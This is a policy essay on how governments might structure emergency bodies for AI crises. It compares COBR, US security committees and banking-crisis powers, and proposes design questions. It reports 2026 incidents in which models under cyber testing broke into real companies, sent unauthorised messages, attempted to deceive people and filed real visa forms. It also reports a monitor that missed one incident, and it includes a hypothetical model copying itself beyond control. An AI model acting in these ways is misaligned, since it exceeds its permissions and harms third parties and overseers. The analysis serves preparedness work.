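# Designing small emergency decision bodies for AI crises: lessons from historical precedents

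## What an emergency decision body is and what an AI emergency would ask of it

An emergency decision body is a small group that can make binding decisions, or recommend them to someone who can, during a crisis that lasts from hours to weeks. Governments set up such groups because their ordinary procedures, such as a regulator's consultation that may take months, are too slow when a decision is needed within days. Ministers or senior officials usually form the core, and police chiefs, generals or scientists join them as the emergency requires. It is an open question how governments, international bodies and AI companies should build such a group for an emergency caused by AI.

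Responding to a crisis involves three jobs, which people often confuse because they can all happen in the same room. Advising means telling the decision-maker what is happening and what each option would probably do. Deciding means choosing, with the authority to make the choice binding, and answering for it afterwards. Coordinating means getting departments, agencies and companies to carry out the choice without getting in each other's way. These jobs need different people and different powers, so an excellent adviser may not be the right person to give orders.

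Four bodies illustrate the difference between advising, coordinating and deciding. ExComm, the group of advisers President Kennedy convened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, debated and advised, and Kennedy decided. The Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council, meets without the president. It mostly coordinates, settling differences between departments and sending the president whatever needs a presidential decision. The UK's Cabinet Office uses COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, to coordinate central government's response to the most serious crises. COBR's members sometimes decide as well, and according to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* they decided to close UK airspace after the attacks of 11 September 2001. SAGE, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, gives COBR scientific guidance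 but does not decide, so it is not an emergency decision body in the sense used here.

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, theft or misuse threatens serious harm and calls for decisions within days. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined one scenario of each kind for the US government: a system that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computers run it), and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The gravest possibility is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Slow harms such as lost jobs fall outside the definition, however serious, because there is time to deal with them through ordinary lawmaking.

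### The test incidents of 2026

In 2024 these were only scenarios. Between July and September 2026, several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and a British government laboratory disclosed real but milder events. In each case, a model being tested on its hacking skills acted against real systems outside the test.

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The dates matter more than the technique for designing a decision body. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw signs in late May that models under test were leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. Testing resumed, and within days the models had broken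 into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, having already reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous AI attacker but could not name the model behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company announced the link on 21 July. From 16 to 20 July, the public knew of an AI-driven attack, but nobody, including OpenAI, knew whose AI it was. The White House first appears in the public record on 23 July, in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), where an official said that the adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation.

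OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began looking on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest of the three dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its July search had missed.

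Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors had left the Meta and Anthropic tests open to the internet, whereas OpenAI's models had found their own way out. Google's model had entered three companies' systems in May, and the contractor that ran the test says it told the relevant developers in late July. Google was the last of the four to confirm its incidents publicly, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had broken the story (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google's head of security engineering said that the model stopped each time it realised the company was real, and that Google had made sure all three companies knew, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

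The government laboratory was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests other organisations' models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the activity ran from 25 to 28 July and included attempts to deceive real people. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but had not expected the models to use it that way. Its security staff received an alert on the morning of the 28th and stopped all the activity within about an hour. They found no resulting harm.

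None of this was loss of control. People could stop the models once they looked, and in some cases the models stopped on their own. But after the first act, people took from about three days, at AISI, to about seven months, in Anthropic's January case, to understand what had happened. Such delays matter for an emergency committee because it cannot meet about an incident until someone notices it.

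The incidents are also hard to classify, which matters for the trigger, the evidence or event that activates an emergency body. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has broken down and corrective measures do not work). Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 includes measurable harm. The OpenAI incident began inside a test and ended inside another company's servers, so an official could argue for either level in good faith. A body whose trigger excluded anything that started in testing would not have met in July.

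### The decisions a body might face

Such a body would have four main decisions to consider, and 2026 offers some guide to each.

An emergency body could restrict access to a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June the White House banned Anthropic from releasing its models to people who are not US citizens, and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* gives a slightly different account, in which Anthropic suspended foreign nationals' access to two models after the government raised a security concern. Its chief executive had reportedly failed to allay that concern in three phone calls with officials. It is hard to tell from these accounts whether the government ordered the restriction or Anthropic yielded to pressure. A body with defined powers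 should at least make clear whether it has issued an order.

An emergency body could order a shutdown. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors, it would let US officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the research model behind its incident because the model was on its own machines (OpenAI, 2026), but an order to the developer would not reach a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

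Warning the public is mostly a problem of timing. Hugging Face warned its users before it knew who had attacked it, and advised them to replace their access credentials, which was useful whoever the attacker was. Early explanations are more likely to need correcting. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' own conduct. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed. A government that had repeated the July explanation would have had to retract it.

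The remaining decision is whether to tell another government. The need could easily arise, as the AISI case shows. A British agency was testing American companies' models when the models approached strangers on an American platform. Wasil and colleagues recommended that the United States build channels for such urgent warnings. Sending a warning also means admitting that something has gone wrong at home.

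### What is unusual about an AI emergency

Officials can send someone to look at a flooding river, but in an AI emergency the developer has most of the evidence and most of the people who can interpret it. The developer may also have caused the problem. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study its models' behaviour. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, objected that the groups got six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs of late May and the last days of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

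A developer can also hold evidence without understanding it. One OpenAI team had seen the signs in May, but the leaders handling the July incident had not. The person who calls the government for a developer may therefore be honest and still wrong about what the company knows.

Software also acts faster than people can meet. The attack described in Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* involved more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Spread evenly over five days, that is nearly 150 an hour, so about 300 would have taken place during a two-hour meeting. Criminals also use AI agents to work quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that took thousands of credentials in under six hours. OpenAI has responded by having staff make the first decision without a meeting.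 For the most severe alerts, they must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Most of the delay in 2026, however, came before anyone raised an alarm, so quicker meetings would not have shortened it.

The decision body's own tools may also fail in an AI emergency. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Meanwhile, the intruding models had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where employees might have discussed how to respond. Automated monitoring can fail less visibly. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of its most worrying incident, the monitor missed the incident because it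 relied on the model's written reasoning and wrongly concluded that the surroundings were simulated. A decision body that relied on AI summaries of the evidence could repeat the same mistake. Its analysts might also be using the model it wants to switch off.

### An invented example: 72 hours

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer tells its government at six on a Friday evening that a copy of its newest model may be running on servers outside the developer's control. The developer does not know whether someone stole the model or the model copied itself.

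At hour 3, nine o'clock that night, six officials are on a call. Their evidence is a log that one of the developer's engineers is reading aloud. They can ask the hosting company to cut off the servers at once, which might stop the copy but might also destroy the only trace of where other copies went. They can watch the servers to learn more, but the copy may spread in the meantime. Or they can ask for easily reversible steps, such as isolating the machines without wiping them and halting the developer's other tests. Nobody on the call is sure which of these actions the group may order and which it can only request.

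By hour 24, on Saturday evening, the server company has isolated one group of machines. A second group is still running in another country, and its owner is not answering. A journalist has part of the story. The officials must decide whether to tell the other government, whether to warn the public before the journalist does, and whether to restrict the developer's commercial models, which hospitals use and which may share whatever weakness let this model escape. The developer's chief executive, who is on the call because nobody else can explain the logs, argues against the restriction.

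By hour 72, on Monday evening, the second group of machines is off. Investigators have found no third copy, though they cannot rule one out, and they now think the copying began a week earlier than the developer said on Friday. The restriction on the commercial models has been in force for two days. The officials can lift it, extend it or hand the matter to an ordinary regulator. Without outside pressure, they will probably extend it, because they would be blamed if they lifted it and another copy turned up, while the harm from extending it would fall on other people.

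### Five design questions

Somebody has to settle five questions before that Friday, and any proposal for an emergency decision body can be judged by how it answers them.

The body's membership rules must settle who takes part, who votes, and whether the developer's chief executive stays on the line while the others decide. Its rules on dissent need to make it likely that if one official thinks the Saturday restriction is a mistake, the others hear the argument before they act. Its rules on records must assign someone to write down what the group knew at hour 3, so that nobody later confuses it with what the group knew at hour 72. Expiry rules must set when the body and its orders lapse if no one acts to renew them. Review rules must establish who examines the decisions afterwards, what access they have to the developer's evidence, and what power they have to change the rules before the next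 emergency.

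## The case for using existing crisis committees

The quickest way to have a decision body ready before that Friday is to use one that already exists. COBR has a room, a secretariat and officials on watch at all hours, and the ministers who attend it run departments with staff and legal powers. On this view, a government should add AI emergencies to its existing crisis plans, put people who understand AI models on the call list, and practise, because a new committee would have to learn how to manage a crisis while one was under way.

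### Why crisis response runs through departments

Paddy McGuinness, the UK's deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that each kind of emergency should still have a lead government department to plan for it and take charge when it happens (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He gave three reasons. He was speaking about emergencies in general, but two of the reasons apply to AI with little change.

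The legal reason is that departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the public agencies that use them, so any central body would have to act through departments unless Parliament moved those powers. In the invented example, the officials had to decide on Saturday whether to restrict a model that hospitals use. The health department already knows whom to call at the hospitals, so a new AI body would probably start by contacting the department.

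McGuinness also warned that if a country concentrates its crisis response in one place, it may be able to do only one thing at a time. An AI attack could hit a power company, a bank and a government department in the same weekend, and each would need help from people who know how that organisation works. His last reason was that civilian departments would have to support the armed forces in a war. This reason applies to AI mainly if a hostile state is behind the emergency.

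Much of the centre's influence is informal. McGuinness said he had only three powers: he could call a meeting that people had to attend, get the Treasury to interfere with a department's money, and have the prime minister reprimand its minister. All three worked because departments knew the prime minister backed him. A new agency outside the Cabinet Office would not automatically have that backing.

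The other witnesses accepted lead departments with less enthusiasm. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister who designed the UK's National Security Council, recalled departments agreeing on a position and the lead minister then doing something quite different when the decision came. She had no better alternative, but wanted other departments involved earlier. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Cabinet Office chief of staff, wanted the Cabinet Office to test departments' assumptions regularly and to lead the response in a catastrophe.

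McGuinness conceded that few departments have many people who can work at the speed a crisis demands, and that officials therefore turn to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the police and the fire service. This matters for AI because, apart from the intelligence agencies, those are not obvious places to find someone who can interpret a model's logs.

### COBR, step by step

The *Amber Book* (2025) is the UK central government's manual for managing any kind of crisis. Under its rules, the department that already makes policy on a risk usually leads the response. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to critical financial services. The lead department coordinates the others, briefs ministers and answers to Parliament. Most emergencies that need central government's help are not escalated beyond it.

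The government uses COBR when the lead department cannot handle a crisis alone. The Cabinet Office may learn of the crisis from a department, its own watch officers or the media. Its staff assess how serious the harm is and how many sectors it affects, and the Prime Minister's Office then decides whether to activate COBR. If the need is unclear, the advice is to activate it and stand it down later if necessary.

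This trigger has an advantage for AI because it depends on an event's actual or possible consequences, so officials would not need to settle whether an incident that began in a test still counts as a test. The guiding thresholds also include rare events that differ substantially from planners' assumptions. However, most of the other thresholds describe visible disruption, and an escaped model may have caused none by Friday night.

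Before ministers meet in COBR, officials normally meet to work out which questions ministers need to answer. The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state then chairs the ministerial meeting, and must act for the whole government rather than one department. COBR has no fixed membership, but those who attend need the authority to commit their departments on the spot. Ministers' decisions there bind the whole government.

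A senior official, the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, can make interim decisions between ministerial meetings. Civil servants can also exercise many of their ministers' legal powers. The six officials on the nine o'clock call could therefore do more than advise if one of their departments held the power they needed.

Departments send situation reports to a team in the COBR secretariat, which combines them into a single summary, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. In the Amber Book's sample timetable for the second day onwards, departments report five hours into the working cycle, the team issues the summary an hour later, and ministers meet an hour after that. Ministers would therefore see information that is about two hours old. The timetable is only indicative, and COBR can work round the clock at first, but the situation could change a lot in two hours during a fast AI attack.

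The same team challenges departments whose reports do not match planning assumptions. This is a sensible check during a flood, when planners know roughly what to expect. In an AI emergency, the assumptions may be wrong, and the team could end up challenging an accurate report. The most important report would also come from a company, which has no duty to the Cabinet Office comparable to a department's.

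The secretariat minutes the main points and the chair's summary of the conclusions. The minutes become part of the government's historic record, but attendees do not receive copies. Instead, they get a list of actions, which the secretariat often displays during the meeting and sends out soon afterwards.

COBR should not normally run for more than three to four weeks, because a long response ties up the people needed for the next crisis. Early in the response, the Senior Responsible Owner should set the conditions for standing it down, and where possible ministers agree to end it at a final meeting. They may return the problem to the lead department or pass it to a new Cabinet committee. During the Covid pandemic, for example, the prime minister chaired one committee on strategy while another minister chaired one on operations.

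In the United States, a problem usually goes first to the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main national security departments. The deputies narrow the options, and recent presidents have usually had them manage crises from day to day. They pass issues they cannot settle to the Principals Committee, which the national security adviser normally chairs. Each president sets the committees' membership and procedure by memorandum, so one president could easily add AI officials and the next could easily remove them.

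### What adaptation looks like

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis management framework, but the government has not settled how to adapt it. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that this will not work unless the framework names AI as a hazard. Each hazard on the framework's list has a lead minister and a national plan. AI is not on the list, so officials would probably use the cyber plan.

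Grundy and Sadler think the cyber plan would convene the wrong people. The plan covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data, and a model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Their other example, a model that escapes its operator and copies itself, is less convincing because the models that broke into Hugging Face caused a cyber incident by any definition. An AI plan would therefore need to draw on the cyber plan as well.

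Under the proposal, the existing framework would include a separate AI crisis plan. Officials would get to know AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts before any emergency. They would also agree in advance on possible responses, such as restricting access to a model or isolating the systems it has affected, and on who can authorise each one. Because many of the companies are abroad, the plan would include lines of communication with foreign governments, especially the United States.

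Grundy and Sadler cite China as the model to follow because it has included AI in its national emergency plan. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, show that the plan itself does fairly little about AI. The plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security as an area for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The four severity levels come from guidelines for generative AI services that a national standards committee issued that September.

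The guidelines also follow the four phases that China's general Emergency Response Law already applied to other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China has therefore done roughly what supporters of using existing emergency systems recommend. But the guidelines give much of the work to the companies that provide AI services, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current rules focus mainly on harmful content and security problems and less on catastrophes. Severity levels can help officials decide when to call a meeting, but not who should attend.

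The UK began 2026 with less in place. The Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, would include loss of control. Its answer on 25 February did not commit to including it (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, the government's term for a problem that causes harm over years. The science department kept a separate AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios.

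A companion question was about which mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the science department's reply of 5 March, Narayan (2026) described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but named no coordinating mechanism.

The government took further steps after the summer's incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. The statement did not name a department to run the second programme. By late September there was also an AI Taskforce with its own security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).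 None of these announcements added loss of control to the National Risk Register.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The same day he read MPs a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) tasks the committee with unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely, but does not list its members or powers or mention a role in emergencies. With that remit, it looks more like the committees that handle long-running problems than like COBR. It could still be useful in an emergency if it had already chosen a lead department and approved a call list.

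### Who leads, and with what powers

The obvious objection is that the first step of COBR's procedure does not cover AI. The government had classed AI as a chronic risk, and the Amber Book does not give chronic risks a lead department because they cut across the whole of government. In the spring, one department kept the register that covered loss of control while another oversaw national crisis planning. By September, the AI minister held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the department for business and science, according to the letter in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A joint post may help the two departments work together, or it may lead each to assume that the other is in charge.

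The objection about powers is more serious. McGuinness's legal argument for departments works only if some department holds the power an emergency requires. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The centre followed this with *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* on 3 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. The ministers gave their two answers only weeks later.

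By autumn the government still had not said which new powers, if any, it wanted. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told a committee chair that the government was considering the full range of interventions. Even a broad new power might not reach far enough, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, and a British minister cannot count on enforcing an order against computers in the United States.

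Defenders of COBR can rightly say that someone would be in charge even if it were unclear which department should lead. The Cabinet Office takes over until the Prime Minister's Office chooses a department, and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, fills in as Senior Responsible Owner or appoints someone else. The Friday meeting would therefore still happen, but it would probably go worse than if a lead department had been named in advance, because that department would have written a plan and trained the official who runs the response. Ministers could fix that without a new committee by listing loss of control as an acute risk and naming a department to lead on it.

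On foreign developers, they answer that a new British agency would face the same limits on acting abroad. COBR at least includes the Foreign Office, which is responsible for contacting other governments and making sure the UK meets any duty to notify them. The government can also act on computers and organisations at home. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

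The remaining objection concerns the missing domestic powers. Parliament would have to create them, but it could give them to an existing department as easily as to a new authority. Supporters of adapting the existing committees should therefore admit that the law would also have to change, but this does not mean the UK needs a different committee.

### What the plans settle

COBR's membership rules are too flexible. The chair decides who attends and can invite outsiders, so the developer's chief executive could join the call, and the chair would decide whether the executive stayed while ministers made their decision. Decisions rest on the chair's summing-up, not a vote. Grundy and Sadler are more specific about which companies and experts to invite, but they treat these outsiders as sources of help and do not discuss their conflicts of interest.

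The Amber Book makes the Cabinet Office responsible for "robust challenge" and asks the Senior Responsible Owner to think about how to prevent groupthink. It gives no one the job of arguing against the option ministers favour. An official who thought the Saturday restriction was a mistake would have to say so unprompted, possibly to the prime minister. The Australian proposal has no rule on dissent either.

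COBR does better on record-keeping. If the secretariat keeps every edition of the information summary with its time of issue, a reader can later see what ministers knew at hour 3 and what they had learned by hour 72. The minutes are less reliable, because attendees who never receive them cannot correct mistakes while they still remember the meeting.

The limit of three to four weeks is guidance and applies only to the COBR response, which continues until someone decides to end it. An order that a department makes under its own powers can outlast that response, so the restriction on the hospitals' model might stay in force long after ministers had stopped meeting about it. The American committees are permanent, so they do not expire when a crisis ends.

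The people who ran the response are the first to review it. COBR's own staff collect the lessons, the lead department submits evidence to any public inquiry, and the Cabinet Office revises the manual every five years or after a novel crisis. The Chinese guidelines likewise ask AI companies to assess their own performance once an emergency is over. A British inquiry into the Friday case would also need the developer's logs, and might have to rely on the developer's goodwill to get them if the company were American.

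## The case for a dedicated AI emergency authority

A crisis committee can use only powers that somebody already holds, however well it runs its meetings. If no law lets any of the six officials on the Friday call order a hosting company to isolate its servers, they can only ask, and the company can take until Sunday to consult its lawyers. Supporters of a dedicated authority want a body with its own specialist staff and with legal powers that lawmakers grant before the emergency. Their best evidence comes from banking, where American officials handled one weekend crisis without the power they said they needed and a later one with it.

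### Lehman in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and New York Federal Reserve president Timothy Geithner called the heads of Wall Street's largest firms to a meeting about Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that was running out of cash. The participants had rank, expertise and a clear deadline, the opening of Asian markets on Sunday evening New York time. But they had no legal procedure for taking over a failing investment bank and winding it down in an orderly way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could do that for ordinary banks but not for investment banks like Lehman.

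The officials therefore needed a buyer. Barclays was interested, but it would have had to guarantee Lehman's trades before its shareholders could vote on the guarantee, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, and panic spread through the financial system.

Whether the law prevented the officials from rescuing Lehman is disputed. The Federal Reserve could lend to almost any firm in an emergency if the loan was properly secured, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, said afterwards that Lehman did not have enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball examined Lehman's finances in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) and concluded that it had enough. If Ball is right, the officials had the power to lend and did not use it, so a new statute might not have changed their decision. A clearer statute would still have made it harder for them to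 say that they had no choice.

A less famous case from the same month is easier to interpret. On 29 September 2008, regulators approved emergency help for Wachovia, an ordinary bank, under a provision called the systemic risk exception, though another bank then bought Wachovia without needing the help. The government had an emergency procedure for ordinary banks but none for the kind of firm in the more famous case.

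Officials used that exception again in March 2023. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March, and California's regulator closed it the next day and put the FDIC in charge. The insurance limit was $250,000, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank at the lowest cost to its insurance fund, which could have left those depositors with losses. Many of them were companies with wages to pay. Customers of similar banks might also have rushed to withdraw their money on Monday.

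Before officials could depart from the cheapest option, at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board had to recommend it in writing. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then had to consult the president and determine that the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that departing from it would prevent or reduce the harm. Both boards voted unanimously to recommend it on Sunday 12 March. Yellen made the determination, and that evening the government announced that all depositors would have their money in the morning. It did the same for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day.

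The weekend response to Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports the case for legal powers better than the case for a new committee, since two existing boards and a minister made the decision. But the FDIC also had staff who had wound up hundreds of banks since 2008 and knew how to reopen one on Monday. No government has comparable staff for AI. Neither the staff nor the powers guaranteed an early warning. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

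### Powers and staff for an AI emergency

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's September 2025 report found that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Whittaker's summary, it proposed that the government's planned AI bill include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. In the invented example, the first power would let officials demand the log at hour 3 instead of listening to an engineer read it aloud. The second would let them order the developer to halt its other tests. The third would authorise Saturday's restriction on the models that hospitals use.

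The centre also wanted companies to report serious incidents to the government and take part in regular exercises. It modelled the framework on the UK's approach to biological security, and cited Covid as a reason to prepare for unlikely events with very large consequences. However, the proposal gives these powers to "the government", so ministers could use them through COBR.

The argument for separate staff is older. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI Emergency Response Unit for the US government. It would forecast which dangerous abilities AI models were close to acquiring, coordinate departments, and alert national security advisers in an emergency. The government would also place auditors inside AI companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It would run at least one hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency from a caller's description. In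 the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees are worried but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Resident auditors would help with the slowest part of the 2026 incidents, the wait for someone to raise an alarm. An auditor might have seen the signs that one OpenAI team saw in May and asked whether the leaders knew about them. The danger is capture, in which a public decision shifts towards the interests of those who supply its expertise. An auditor who spends every day at one company and depends on its engineers for explanations may come to share their view of what is normal.

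A dedicated authority would combine the warning and coordination role of Wasil and colleagues' proposed unit with the power to give orders in the British proposal. It could also use quiet periods to run drills, read incident reports and visit developers. A department's crisis team would have less time for this because it also handles other emergencies, such as floods.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, would make an existing federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's lead on AI risks rather than create a new authority. It would also set up a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. Officials would plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing as a fallback in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. The report expects those arrangements to fall short because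 openness will become more expensive for companies over time. It seems odd, then, to leave the legal powers until later, since Congress is unlikely to pass a law within days if a crisis hits.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A department would have more staff and standing than a small unit. But the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so politicians who wanted only the department would have to accept both or vote against both.

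### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States now has a Super Intelligence Force, whose name suggests a dedicated AI emergency authority. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department.

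The Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Clayton had said the Force would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

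At the meeting, the leaders commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and asked Michael to build a system for developers to report incidents. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

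The first case shows how much the government depended on companies to report incidents. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Officials processed none of them. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic reported the episode itself. A company that kept quiet would have been harder to catch, because the government had none of the on-site inspectors that Wasil and colleagues had recommended.

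The Force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and members discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

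So far, the Force has advised and coordinated. It could usefully become the first place developers call, but someone else would still have to give the orders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicted that the Force would offer voluntary guidance while companies set their own standards, and would consider whether the government needed further powers as a backstop. A caller might also reach the wrong office, because in November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is meant to stop bad actors from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

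### Proposals for a power to shut models down

On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed much stronger state powers over AI, which Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents as the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to submit to independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The testing may matter as much as the shutdown power, because it would give officials some evidence of their own before an emergency began.

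The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If Becerra succeeds, California will have an advantage over the UK, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But a state authority could conflict with a federal one. In the Friday case, federal investigators might want to watch the escaped copy to find out where it had spread, while California ordered the developer to shut everything down.

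The day after Newsom's announcement, three members of Congress from both parties, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline for a SAFE AI Act that would also allow emergency shutdowns (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A national law could apply the same rules to developers in every state, but nobody can check who would order a shutdown, or on what evidence, until the outline becomes a bill.

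The AI Kill Switch Act, which two other members had introduced in July, is more specific on one of these points, because it would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Without that duty, officials could issue a valid order on Saturday and find that nobody at the company knew how to carry it out. Throttling would also let officials restrict the hospitals' models without switching them off.

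The European Commission already has comparable powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Formally, the Commission "requests" these steps, but it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office has specialist staff for this work, so the Commission comes closer than the Super Intelligence Force to a dedicated authority.

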